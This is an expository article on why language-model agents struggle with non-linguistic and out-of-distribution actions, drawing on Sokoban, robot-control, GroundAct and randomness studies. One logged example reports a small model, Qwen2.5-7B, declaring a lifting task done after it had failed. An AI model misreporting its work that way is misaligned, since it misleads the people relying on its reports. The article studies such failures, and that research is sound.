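# Why language-model agents fail at non-linguistic and out-of-distribution actions

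## How a language-model agent acts, and the claim about where it fails

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it in a loop, where software executes the model's output as an action and feeds the result back as new text. Such agents write code, shop on websites, play games and control robots, with uneven results. For example, a model can explain a puzzle well but play it badly. Agents have particular trouble with two kinds of action. An action is non-linguistic if choosing it correctly depends on information that text rarely records, such as how hard to grip a cup, even if the agent expresses the action in words. An action is out-of-distribution if the situation, the action itself, its effect or the combination of these is unlike the model's training data.

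### One step of a game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box stands on a target. The player can push a box but never pull it, so many moves are irreversible and a single mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable. That is why *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used it to test planning, well before anyone gave it to language models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, print a short game that a language model played from this board:

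```
######
#___O#
#__X_#
###P##
######
######
```

The hash marks are walls, the underscores are empty floor, O is the target, X is the box and P is the player. A person sees the grid as a picture, but the model receives it as a string of characters with a line break after every sixth, so the square above the player is the character seven places earlier. The prompt also contains the rules, the key to the symbols, the four legal moves (Up, Down, Left, Right) and the required format. The model must write its reasoning between one pair of tags, then its moves between another pair, with two vertical bars between moves.

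On the first turn the model's reasoning was that it had reached the target and needed to go right and push it. Its answer was Right, Right, Up. A parser, a small piece of ordinary code, took the text between the answer tags, split it at the bars and passed the three moves to the game. Both moves to the right ran into a wall, and the third pushed the box up one square. The game deducted 0.1 points per move, for a reward of −0.3, and produced a new board, which went into the prompt for the second turn.

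The puzzle can be solved in four moves (Up, Left, Up, Right), and Up was the only first move that could change the board. The model took eight moves over three turns, and its reasoning on the first two turns was wrong about where the objects were. It still got the box onto the target and earned +1 on the last turn. Wang and colleagues present the game as a warning about training, because rewarding the outcome also rewards any confused reasoning that came before it.

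### The working vocabulary

The set of actions an environment accepts is its action space. In Sokoban it has four members; in WebShop, a simulated shopping site that Wang and colleagues also used, it includes any search phrase and any link on the page. A policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. In the notation of reinforcement learning, at step $t$ the policy $\pi_\theta$ draws an action from the current state $s_t$ and the history $\tau_{<t}$, and the environment answers with a reward and a new state:

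$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, \tau_{<t}), \qquad (r_t, s_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

For a language-model agent the policy has an odd construction, because the model gives probabilities to tokens and the game wants moves. If $y$ is a complete output and $y_i$ its $i$-th token, the chance that the agent's answer is Up is the summed probability of every text from which the parser would extract Up:

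$$\Pr(\text{Up} \mid s) = \sum_{y\,:\,\mathrm{parse}(y)=\text{Up}} \; \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid s, y_{<i})$$

The agent has no separate component for evaluating moves, so anything that makes one text more likely than another also affects which move it chooses, including habits of phrasing unrelated to boxes.

The harness is the software that presents observations, extracts actions and manages the model's memory. It is as much a part of the policy as the model is, and changing it can change the score. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models the coordinates of the player, the box and the target in one extra line of the Sokoban prompt. Success in a single attempt rose from 45.8% to 55.1% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, without further training. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did not improve with the same line (16.3%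 without it, 15.7% with it) until further training taught it to use the coordinates. These results come from single runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Pretraining is the first of three kinds of training that shape the model itself. It teaches the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, most of which people wrote for other people. This stage does not reward the model for getting a task done.

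Imitation learning applies the same objective to an expert's recorded actions. Wang and colleagues used a search program to solve Sokoban puzzles and trained a model on 1,000 of the solutions. The trained model had a 74.6% success rate.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need an expert to imitate. The agent acts, the environment scores the result, and training raises the probability of the tokens that led to high scores. When Wang and colleagues compared a stabilised version of RL with imitation, the RL agent reached 20.3% on Sokoban. In another of their experiments, agents allowed up to six moves a turn reached 33.6%, still less than half the score of imitation.

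### The argument

The claim that fluent text hides weak action is easy to state as a mood and harder to state as an argument. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A model's skill is greatest where text records the activity.
2. Text records some actions poorly or not at all.
3. Describing a task does not require the skill of acting in it.
4. So fluent description can outrun goal-directed action, and general-purpose problem solving exposes this, because a general-purpose agent cannot choose its tasks.

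Results from larger models give some support to the claim that an agent's skill at a task depends on how much has been written about it. Wang and colleagues repeated their training with larger models and found clear gains on WebShop, where the agent reads product descriptions and types searches, but only marginal gains on Sokoban and FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice on a grid. They attribute the difference to the grid games' small overlap with pretraining data. Without training on the game, GPT-4o solved 27.7% of their Sokoban puzzles, not far above the 20.7% solved by a trained model with half a billion parameters. But WebShop and Sokoban also differ in other ways. For example, a shopper can go back after clicking the wrong product, but a Sokoban player can't retrieve a box pushed into a corner. Chen and colleagues also measured 45.8% for GPT-OSS-20B on boards of the same size,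 which suggests that the low scores of 2024's models were not an upper limit, though the two groups' settings differed. A fair test would compare tasks of equal difficulty that differ only in how familiar their text is. Equal performance on both would be strong evidence against this claim.

The second step, that text leaves out information an action needs, is hard to deny for some actions. Nobody writes down the pressure of each finger while tying a shoe. The step would still fail for a given action if the missing information could be recovered from text indirectly. Showing this would require a model trained only on text that either performed the action well or encoded the missing quantity in its internal activity. A robot that learned from video would not show it, because its information came from elsewhere. The premise is weaker for Sokoban than it looks, because people have written plenty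 about the game, although text in which a board string leads to a good move is scarce. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how vigilant models are in agentic tasks, still treats Sokoban as more likely than its other tasks to be out of distribution for frontier models. This is a judgement that could be roughly tested using perplexity, which measures how surprising a string is to a model.

The opening game is a small example of describing and acting being separate, since the description was wrong but the moves worked. The same 2026 paper reports the more usual case, in which the description is right but the action is poor. In Sokoban, the values that models assigned to actions reliably separated benevolent actions from malicious ones, yet the models still showed a lack of vigilance, as they had in more ordinary tasks. Part of that may be ignorance, because the models were also worse at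 identifying harmful moves in Sokoban than elsewhere. Only the rest belongs to the knowing-doing gap, the difference between the action a model's own statements support and the one it takes. The premise that describing and acting are separate would be in doubt if, over many tasks, the accuracy of a model's description predicted its success so closely that no such gap was left.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that language-model agents can fail at these actions, and nothing in the premises makes the weakness permanent. Imitation raised a small model's score on Sokoban to 74.6%, and *Thinking by Doing* (2025) reports 78.6% for a model that learned by acting over many turns, though its score fell to about 50% on two sets of harder puzzles. The last step of the argument depends on who chooses the tasks. A developer who knows that an agent will face Sokoban can train it on Sokoban,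 but a general-purpose agent gets whatever tasks its users bring, so training on individual games helps only if it transfers. Chen and colleagues found no such transfer when they trained a small model on Sokoban and tested it on FrozenLake, where it scored 15.9%, against 17.2% for the model without that training. This is weak evidence either way because it covers one small model and one pair of games. Wide transfer from a few trained games to many untrained ones would be the most direct evidence against the argument as a claim about general-purpose agents.

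### The forum debate of 2024

A broader version of this dispute ran through 2024 on LessWrong, an internet forum with much discussion of AI risk. In June, a member called eggsyntax posted *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, about whether language models can reason in general, which eggsyntax defined as thinking carefully step by step, including in novel situations. The answer mattered for forecasts because, if models could not do this and further scaling would not help, human-level AI would require at least one more breakthrough.

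The sceptics in the post were François Chollet, who designed the ARC visual puzzles (the third edition, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions), and Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning. Chollet held that models only appear to reason, because they have seen so many problems to match against. Kambhampati similarly held that what models do is closer to approximate retrieval than to reasoning. As evidence for their side, the post said that models did badly on ARC, on trip planning and meeting scheduling, and on Blocksworld, a classic exercise in rearranging coloured blocks. Performance on Blocksworld dropped to almost nothing when researchers replaced the ordinary words with arbitrary ones.

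A commenter quickly undermined the scheduling evidence by finding a meeting problem in the benchmark whose solution depended on a travel time that the text never gave. Others objected that the disguised Blocksworld was needlessly confusing, with sentences in which one object could "feast" another, and that people would struggle with it too. The post's author was undecided, and gave a 65% probability that the current architecture, with tools, would go on to do original AI research.

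Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, had obtained very good ARC results by connecting GPT-4o to a Python interpreter, and one reader credited Greenblatt rather than the model. The same author, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as egg syntax, proposed testing this by putting a weaker model into the same harness. If the results got much worse, a substantial part of the performance had come from the model. This is still a sensible way to judge how much the model contributed.

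OpenAI then released o1-preview, which was trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Kambhampati's group tested it, and *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (eggsyntax, November 2024) reported the results. On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview scored 97.8%, up from an earlier best of 57.6%. On the disguised version it scored 52.8%, while earlier models had scored 0.8% without an example and 4.3% with one. When a commenter suspected that the benchmarks had leaked into the training data, eggsyntax replied that accuracy dipped when the researchers randomised the disguise again, but stayed about fifty times that of the best earlier model. The estimate for original AI research rose from 65% to 80%.

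This result counts against the claim that language models cannot plan outside familiar wording. It counts less against the premise that skill follows the written record. Blocksworld and its disguised version are the same puzzle in different words, so comparing them is close to the fair test described above, and o1-preview still scored 45 points lower on the disguised version.

Blocksworld also takes place entirely in text, so the result is little evidence about actions that text doesn't record. A commenter on the November post argued that models reach the world only through what people have cared to put into language, and would therefore have blind spots about things like touch, which seems to matter for people's intuitive grasp of physics. The author replied that predicting text fully requires modelling whatever produced it, including the physical world, and that text-only models build internal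 maps of the globe from which simple linear probes can read latitude and longitude. The author added that token prediction also seemed to be working for video and, reportedly, for robots. The commenter then looked at the robotics literature, reported that it conflicted with some of their own predictions, and left those predictions in place for accountability.

In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a later page that gathers the series, the author considers the question answered and sees no fundamental architectural limit. The author is 85% confident that, if progress continues as expected, such models will contribute meaningfully to AI research, and 80% confident that they will do most cognitive tasks as well as most people. These forecasts do not cover touch or movement.

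## What makes an action non-linguistic

Whether an action is non-linguistic depends on the information used to choose it, such as how heavy and slippery a cup is when a robot grips it. How the action is encoded can't settle the question, because every action of a language-model agent is either output as tokens or produced by a decoder attached to the model's internal activity. Some robots already output their movements as tokens, the same way a chatbot outputs words.

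Robot control shows this most clearly, because engineers have changed the encoding several times while the tasks have stayed much the same.

### Turning movements into model outputs

A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, but a robot arm's movements vary continuously. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) handles this by dividing the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins and writing an action as a row of bin numbers. An action specifies the hand's movement in three directions, its rotation about three axes, how far the gripper opens, and whether to end the task. The paper gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which has seven numbers although the format requires eight.

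Suppose that one dimension covers 10 cm, from 50 mm left of centre to 50 mm right of it. The width of each bin is

$$\Delta = \frac{100\ \text{mm}}{256} \approx 0.39\ \text{mm}$$

To encode a movement of 23 mm to the right, the software measures it from the left end of the range (73 mm), divides by the bin width and rounds down, which gives bin 186. Decoding returns the middle of that bin, 22.85 mm, so the arm stops 0.15 mm short. The error never exceeds half a bin, or about 0.2 mm, which hardly matters for moving a cup. But 256 bins spread over a metre would each be 3.9 mm wide. Small errors can also grow over a long task.

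Brohan and colleagues built versions of RT-2 from two existing models that take both images and text, using some of each model's tokens to represent robot actions. PaLI-X already had a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so they used those. PaLM-E did not, so they reassigned its 256 least-used tokens. After training on robot data, a token that had stood for a rare fragment of text now stood for a distance. The model still predicted it the same way it predicted words, but the sentences in which the token had previously appeared didn't help the model choose it. Training on web data did help the model recognise unfamiliar objects and follow new kinds of command, but its physical skills stayed within the range of its robot data.

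Binning also produces long outputs. As *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains, a movement of $T$ time steps in $D$ dimensions takes $T \times D$ tokens, so 50 steps in seven dimensions take 350 tokens, and the model has to generate them one after another. Speed was already a problem for RT-2, whose largest version could produce only one to three actions a second.

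Compression shortens the sequence of action tokens. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the FAST family of tokenizers, which use a discrete cosine transform to rewrite a stretch of movement as a sum of waves. Smooth movements need only a few waves. Byte-pair encoding, which also builds the vocabularies of many language models, then merges common runs of the resulting numbers into single tokens. The version of FAST in *DFM-VLA* (2026) has a vocabulary of 1,024 action tokens.

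When quantities are represented as tokens, the usual training penalty also ignores how far a wrong value is from the right one, because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the right answer is bin 186, the penalty is the same whether the model puts the rest of its probability on bin 187 or on bin 3. *DFM-VLA* tries to account for distance with a second tokenizer, which gives numerically close movements similar internal representations.

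Other designs drop action tokens and attach a head, a smaller network that turns the model's internal activity directly into real numbers. The simplest head predicts one movement and learns by reducing its distance from the recorded one. This can go wrong if some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, because a compromise between them goes straight into it. Flow matching avoids the compromise by learning to turn random noise into a movement. During training, software mixes a recorded movement $a$ with noise $\epsilon$ in proportion $t$, and the head $v_\phi$ learns the direction from one to the other, given the image and instruction $c$:

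$$a_t = (1-t)\,a + t\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\phi(a_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - a) \big\|^2$$

To act, the robot starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted direction back to $t=0$. Different starting noise can take the robot to the left or the right of the obstacle. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats the model π0 as the reference design. π0 has one network for images and instructions and a smaller "action expert" that generates the movement by flow matching.

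Robot models of 2026 use both tokens and continuous heads. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares four families of design: one uses FAST tokens, one predicts numbers directly, and two use flow matching. The open robot model in *A1* (2026) comes in two versions with different continuous heads. Continuous heads allow smooth, fine control. But *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) points to evidence that tokens make training more effective and preserve more of what the original model had learned about images and language, though they are slow to generate. *Physical AI* also reports that a version of π0 with FAST tokens matches the flow-matching version with less training compute. Some developers combine the two, although *X-Tokenizer* (2026) cautions that this depends on the tokens carrying some meaning, rather than arbitrary bin numbers.

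These choices affect speed, precision and the cost of training. None of them changes what the arm needs to know about the cup.

### Hard cases

More precisely, an action is non-linguistic to the extent that the relevant facts do not reach the agent in words, or that hardly anyone has written down how to act on them. It is not enough that training text omits the current facts, such as the state of a particular kitchen this morning, because that is true of every action. An agent learns those facts from its observations, and training text can teach it how to act on them.

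A chess move written as Nf3 is linguistic, even though people play chess on a board. The list of earlier moves determines the position exactly, and many books contain games with commentary. Finding the best move can still be very hard, but that doesn't make the move non-linguistic, because the definition is about missing information rather than difficult calculation.

A line of code depends mostly on other text, such as the rest of the program, the documentation and the last error message. It becomes less linguistic when it depends on something like the timing of two processes on a busy server. A tool call looks like code, but whether it is linguistic depends on what the tool affects. An agent can search a library catalogue using only words, but it needs knowledge of the river to open a dam's gates by 12 degrees.

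Many help pages include the instruction to click Save, but hardly any give the button's position in pixels, because it changes with the size of the window. A click at (412, 305) is therefore non-linguistic, even though it is written in digits. The same click becomes linguistic if the harness lists the buttons by name and lets the agent pick one. An order for 140 crates of milk can also become more linguistic. The quantity depends on recent sales, current stock and the delivery time, and once the harness puts the shop's records into the prompt, much of the decision is arithmetic that textbooks cover. The rest may depend on a manager's unwritten sense that Saturday's street market will bring in more customers.

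Pressing an unlabelled button on an unfamiliar machine is a more purely non-linguistic action. There is no written description of what the button does, so the agent has to press it to find out. The results can still be recorded as text, in a log of presses and their effects that serves as a sort of manual.

Text seldom shows when waiting was the right choice, because writers tend to skip the time in which nothing happens. Recipes and paint labels are exceptions. A language model also produces output whenever the harness calls it, so it can wait only if the action space includes waiting.

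A practical test for such cases is to imagine a competent person in another room who receives only the text the agent receives. A strong chess player could choose a good move from there, but nobody could judge the grip on a cup from text alone. If the person could choose well and the agent still fails, missing information does not explain the failure. Sokoban mostly passes this test, since a patient person could copy the string of characters onto squared paper and solve the puzzle. The test also avoids the circularity of calling an action non-linguistic merely because agents are bad at it.

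### Conditions that the instruction leaves out

Even when every action is described in words, the wording may not show which actions will work. *CWM* (2026) notes that in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation where an agent picks from a list of actions at each step, the lists are long and include many actions that sound plausible but are physically wrong.

*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than *RAGEN*, studied a related problem on a larger scale. Its benchmark contains 16,592 tasks in 1,500 simulated settings, mainly workplaces such as laboratories and offices. The simulation is entirely text, and the agent has to explore to find the written values of properties like weight and temperature. An agent told to clean a table must first pick up a cloth, which adds "clean" to its available commands. Agents also have a load limit, and two agents must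 work together to carry an object above it. A single model controls both agents in these tasks.

The researchers ran 15 models on 2,800 test tasks, three times each. They report that models succeed on 85–96% of tasks when the instruction fully specifies the action, but only 29–53% when feasibility depends on a state of the environment that the instruction doesn't mention. The detailed results support a narrower claim, because the lower range comes from a single category, compound collaboration, which also requires the model to combine tool use, teamwork and judgements of capacity. One sample instruction in that category, "cooperatively repair the malfunctioning television", explicitly calls for cooperation.

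A fairer comparison is between explicit collaboration, where the instruction tells the agents to work together, and implicit collaboration, where the model has to work this out from an object's weight. These are success rates in per cent for five of the models:

| Model | Direct command | Explicit collaboration | Implicit collaboration | Tool use | Comparing attributes | Compound collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
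| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 91.0 | 89.9 | 55.7 | 53.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 56.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 38.5 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 22.2 | 1.0 |

The two Claude models, both from 2026, did almost as well without the hint as with it, while GPT-4o lost 12.5 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 19. The categories contain different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure only the effect of the missing hint, but it suggests that strong models can now handle a single unmentioned condition most of the time. They have more trouble combining several conditions, and they also have trouble comparing quantities, as in an instruction to move the heaviest box. On those comparisons, the newer Claude models scored below GPT-4o.

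One logged task was to move a 100 kg genome sequencer with two agents that could each carry 9 kg. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both agents lift it together and finished in nine steps. Qwen2.5-7B sent one agent to lift it alone, received a message that 100 kg exceeded the 9 kg limit, tried the same lift again and later declared the task done. In reality, two agents with a combined limit of 18 kg could not carry 100 kg, so the simulator evidently requires two agents for anything too heavy for one. The task therefore involves very little physics and tests whether a model notices when this rule applies.

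Wang and colleagues also gave models a complete description of the environment from the start. This raised Qwen2.5-72B's success at tool use from 56.4% to 84.0%, presumably because the model no longer had to search for the tool. On implicit collaboration, the same model's success fell from 65.4% to 42.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to the model having more trouble picking out the one relevant weight among the irrelevant details. If so, having the information in text is not enough, and too much text can make it harder to use.

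The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate 20,346 examples from successful runs by the 72-billion-parameter model. Its success rate rose from 0.6% to 76.3% on direct commands, but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on implicit collaboration, where the instruction doesn't ask for cooperation. The researchers conclude that imitation taught the model how to carry out commands but not when physical limits call for a partner. However, the trained model succeeded only 22.5% of the time even when the instruction asked for cooperation, so part of its weakness was in cooperation itself.

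These tasks are linguistic by the test of the person in another room, because a careful reader of the same text could do them. GroundAct is therefore evidence that following an instruction and fitting an action to its circumstances are different skills. It provides little evidence about information that never reaches text, and GroundAct lists continuous control and physical feedback among its simulation's omissions.

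### Choosing at random

A random choice fits the definition, even though the right choice doesn't depend on any fact about the world. A guard who checks four doors in an unpredictable order needs no special knowledge of the doors, but does need the result of a coin toss or something like it, which no text can supply in advance. A language model has one source of chance, since software normally draws each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns. The model could therefore act randomly if it spread those probabilities correctly over the possible actions.

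In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers follow a requested distribution. They sent each prompt 1,024 times in separate calls, so the model never saw its earlier answers. The prompts asked for a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, a number between 0 and 1, or a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The main comparison covered Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

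All four failed all three tests. A goodness-of-fit test gives a p-value, the probability that a truly random source would miss the target by at least as much, and researchers usually reject the match if it is below 0.05. The highest of the twelve p-values was about $2 \times 10^{-42}$. With a thousand samples, even a moderate bias gives a tiny p-value, so the kinds of error are more informative. Models favoured particular numbers, such as 7 and 42. When choosing among left, right, up, down and fire, they favoured "up", but after the researchers reordered the words in the prompt, they favoured "left" and "right". One summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the claim that an internal random number generator had produced a 3, but the model then answered 8.

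A security game showed what this can cost. The prompt told the model to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker who has watched long enough will go for the server with the smallest inspection probability $p_i$, and succeeds with probability

$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

If the guard inspects every server with equal probability, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, the lowest rate any guard can achieve. The attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because the latter two inspected the server they chose least often only about once in a thousand calls. Gu and colleagues suggest that failures like this may be one cause of the knowing-doing gap, because a model can identify the right policy and still be unable to carry it out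 when the policy requires random choices.

Other researchers got similar results. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each, and ten of the models failed on all 15. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, its answer moved to B, so it was reading the instruction. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

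Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the requested and actual probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The error runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap, and always answering A gives an error of 0.3. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.52 with plain sampling, 0.43 with the best of seven modified prompts, and 0.03 when the model described the distribution. Describing a distribution already stated in the prompt takes little more than copying, so this comparison overstates what the model knows. The public opinion test is more demanding because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Compared with real surveys, the error was 0.22 when the model described the distribution and 0.46 when the researchers collected separate answers from simulated respondents.

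Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token, does not solve the problem. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the two likeliest answers were more than 14 nats apart, meaning that the model gave its favourite over a million times the probability of the next. Temperature divides that gap. To turn 14 nats into a 70/30 split, the temperature would have to be

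$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17$$

and the highest setting that OpenAI allows is 2. Gu and colleagues did try much higher temperatures on other models. The results came closer to the target but still failed the tests, and the models increasingly broke the required answer format.

Part of the trouble comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When Gu and colleagues made models answer immediately, the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit between 5% and 14% probability, while the finished version put 97% on just two digits. Jang and colleagues tracked OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage of its training, and found that the average error grew from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.44 at the end. Extra training alone did not raise the error. Qwen2.5 had an error of 0.20 after pretraining and 0.17 after further training on trillions of non-instruction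 tokens, but 0.54 in its instruction-tuned version. The pretrained models were also unreliable, and each of the three that Jang and colleagues compared in detail failed at least two of the five tasks. Still, missing information in text only partly explains why models fail at random choice, because later training also suppresses the randomness they had after pretraining.

Giving an agent a random number generator does not always make its choices random. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code. The models called the standard random function, but the results were still badly skewed. A generator computes its numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the software that ran the code probably used the same seed every time. When the prompt also told the models to take the seed from the clock, Gemini 3.0 Pro did so and its results were good, but the Gemini 2.5 models did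 not always follow the instruction. Even with seeds taken from the clock, calls made at nearly the same moment could still produce biased results.

The researchers also removed the code-running tool and had models do a random-number generator's arithmetic step by step from a seed in the prompt. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B got the right digit over 90% of the time. When the models had to invent the seed, the bias returned because they favoured certain seeds. In another test, the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1, and Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters converted it into digits or bell-curve values that passed the statistical tests. A flow-matching robot similarly gets its randomness from noise supplied by ordinary software. These results fit the definition well, since the models could do the rest of the task once they had the one piece of information they could not get from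 text.

One objection is that working through a generator or writing new code for every choice is inefficient for an agent that makes many random choices, and that something must track the generator's state between calls. Gu and colleagues respond by proposing a sampling tool that stores its own state, although they did not test one. In doing so, they concede much of the objection, because such a tool is easy to build, and a developer who knows that an agent must patrol servers at random can include it.

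The agent still has to recognise when a choice should be random. In another of the study's examples, Gemini models wrote multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer at C far too often. A human examiner would know to randomise the position, but the prompt didn't ask for this. Even a model with a perfect random generator would have had no instruction to call it.

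## What makes an action out of distribution

An agent can have every fact it needs in words and still choose badly because the case is unlike those it was trained on. The same action can therefore be out of distribution for one model and routine for another.

One step of an agent's experience consists of a situation $s$, an action $a$ and the situation $s'$ that follows. Training data contain some of these triples often and others rarely or never. The probability of a triple splits into three factors:

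$$p(s, a, s') = p(s)\; p(a \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a)$$

An action can be out of distribution in four ways. The situation $s$ can be unfamiliar, so $p(s)$ is low, as with a Sokoban board written as a string of hash marks. The action $a$ can be rare in every training situation, such as calling a tool named Tool_a2fb. A familiar action can have a changed effect, which alters the probability of the next situation, $p(s' \mid s, a)$. For example, a tool that used to return half the price of a ticket might start returning a tenth of it. Finally, $s$ and $a$ can each be common but rarely occur together, so $p(a \mid s)$ is low. An agent that has always looked up a shop's address before its phone number may have to start with the phone number.

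An agent can see an unfamiliar board or tool name before it acts. If an action's effect has changed, the agent may find out only after acting, unless the documentation mentions the change. An agent that doesn't compare the result with what it expected will carry on as before. Agents can also miss visible novelty, for instance by mistaking a new game for one they know.

None of this settles whether the action is linguistic, as these examples show:

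| | Familiar from training | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Linguistic** | Playing a standard chess opening | Choosing Tool_a2fb after reading its description |
| **Non-linguistic** | Gripping a cup, for a robot with thousands of cup demonstrations | Gripping a live fish, for the same robot |

The robot doesn't learn from text how slippery either object is, but it has practiced with the cup. Tool_a2fb is unfamiliar only in name, and its description contains everything the agent needs.

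### Measuring how familiar a situation is

Nobody can search everything a language model has read, and every situation is new in some detail, so researchers need an indirect measure of familiarity. Chen and colleagues used perplexity. Software feeds the model a written board one token at a time and records the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. For a board $x$ of $N$ tokens, the perplexity is

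$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Chen and colleagues treat a state as out of distribution if the model's perplexity is far above the level of random guessing. In Sokoban that level is 7, because a cell can hold seven things: a wall, empty floor, a target, a box, the player, a box on a target or the player on a target. Someone who knew these seven symbols and nothing else about the game could give each one a probability of 1/7, which results in a perplexity of exactly 7.

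Qwen2.5-1.5B had a perplexity of 163.9 on Sokoban boards. Its perplexity was 187.1 on FrozenLake, where a cell has only six possible values, and 15.5 on a four-by-four Sudoku, where a cell has five. Perplexity was lower in two environments described in ordinary English, even though the next token could be almost anything in the model's vocabulary. It was 11.7 on WebShop and 6.0 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, so the researchers classed both as familiar.

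Adding a line of coordinates to each grid game, such as "Player (P) is at (4,3)", lowered perplexity to 19.6 on Sokoban, 15.4 on FrozenLake and 7.3 on Sudoku. All three are still above the random-guess level, so by the researchers' standard the boards were still unfamiliar, though less so than before.

The drop may also exaggerate how much easier the boards became to read. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, and the added line is fairly predictable English. Suppose that the grid takes up 30% of the tokens and stays exactly as surprising as before, while the new line takes up 70% and has a perplexity of 7.9. The average still falls to the reported value:

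$$163.9^{0.3} \times 7.9^{0.7} \approx 19.6$$

The random-guess level also has a weakness, because it assumes one token per cell and tokenizers often merge runs of symbols. If a token covered three cells, a random guesser would face $7^3 = 343$ possibilities, and a perplexity of 163.9 would be better than guessing. The choice of baseline matters most for Sudoku, whose perplexity of 15.5 isn't far from WebShop's 11.7. Sudoku counts as unfamiliar and WebShop as familiar mainly because the baseline is five symbols for Sudoku and a whole vocabulary for WebShop.

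Chen and colleagues present perplexity as a measure of how familiar the string is, not how difficult the task is. In their results, Sudoku had by far the lowest perplexity of the three grid games, but the untrained model solved only 1.6% of its Sudokus, compared with 16.3% of its Sokoban puzzles. Perplexity on the board also doesn't reflect changes in what an action does. If the boxes in Sokoban became too heavy to push, the board would look the same and its perplexity wouldn't change.

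In another experiment, the researchers kept the sentence about positions but filled it with random coordinates at every step of training. The agent's success rate stayed low and erratic, whereas with correct coordinates it rose steadily. Both versions used the same familiar phrasing, so the improvement depended on the model knowing where things were, not on the phrasing alone.

### Exploration collapse

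Unfamiliar boards also affected what the agent learned from reinforcement learning (RL). Chen and colleagues report Pass@1, the share of puzzles the agent solves in a single attempt, and Pass@8, the share it solves at least once in eight attempts. If Pass@8 is much higher than Pass@1, the agent can find solutions but doesn't find them reliably, so RL has successful attempts to reinforce.

On Sokoban, ordinary RL raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's Pass@1 from 16.3% to 25.6%, but its Pass@8 fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. Dividing Pass@1 by Pass@8 gives a rough estimate of how often the model succeeded on puzzles it could solve at all. This rose from about a third of attempts to about three-quarters, but the model could solve fewer puzzles, and its repeated attempts at each puzzle had become more alike. The researchers call this exploration collapse. But in WebShop and ALFWorld, both rates rose sharply during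 training.

The collapse was less general than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers trained four small models on three grid games. On FrozenLake, Pass@8 fell for all four. On Sokoban, it fell clearly only for Qwen2.5-1.5B, barely changed for a larger Qwen model, and rose for the other two. Most of the models could not solve Sudoku before or after ordinary RL, so their Pass@8 had little room to fall.

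Chen and colleagues argue that an agent with a poor grasp of the board and its rules settles on the first route that earns a reward. Their perplexity results fit this explanation but don't establish it, since the grid games differ from the shopping and household tasks in much more than wording. Another explanation, from the paper on the SCOUT training method, is that exploring with a large model takes too much computation.

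### Learning the rules before the reward

Chen and colleagues' remedy, SPA (Self Play Agent), has the model learn how the game behaves before RL rewards it for winning.

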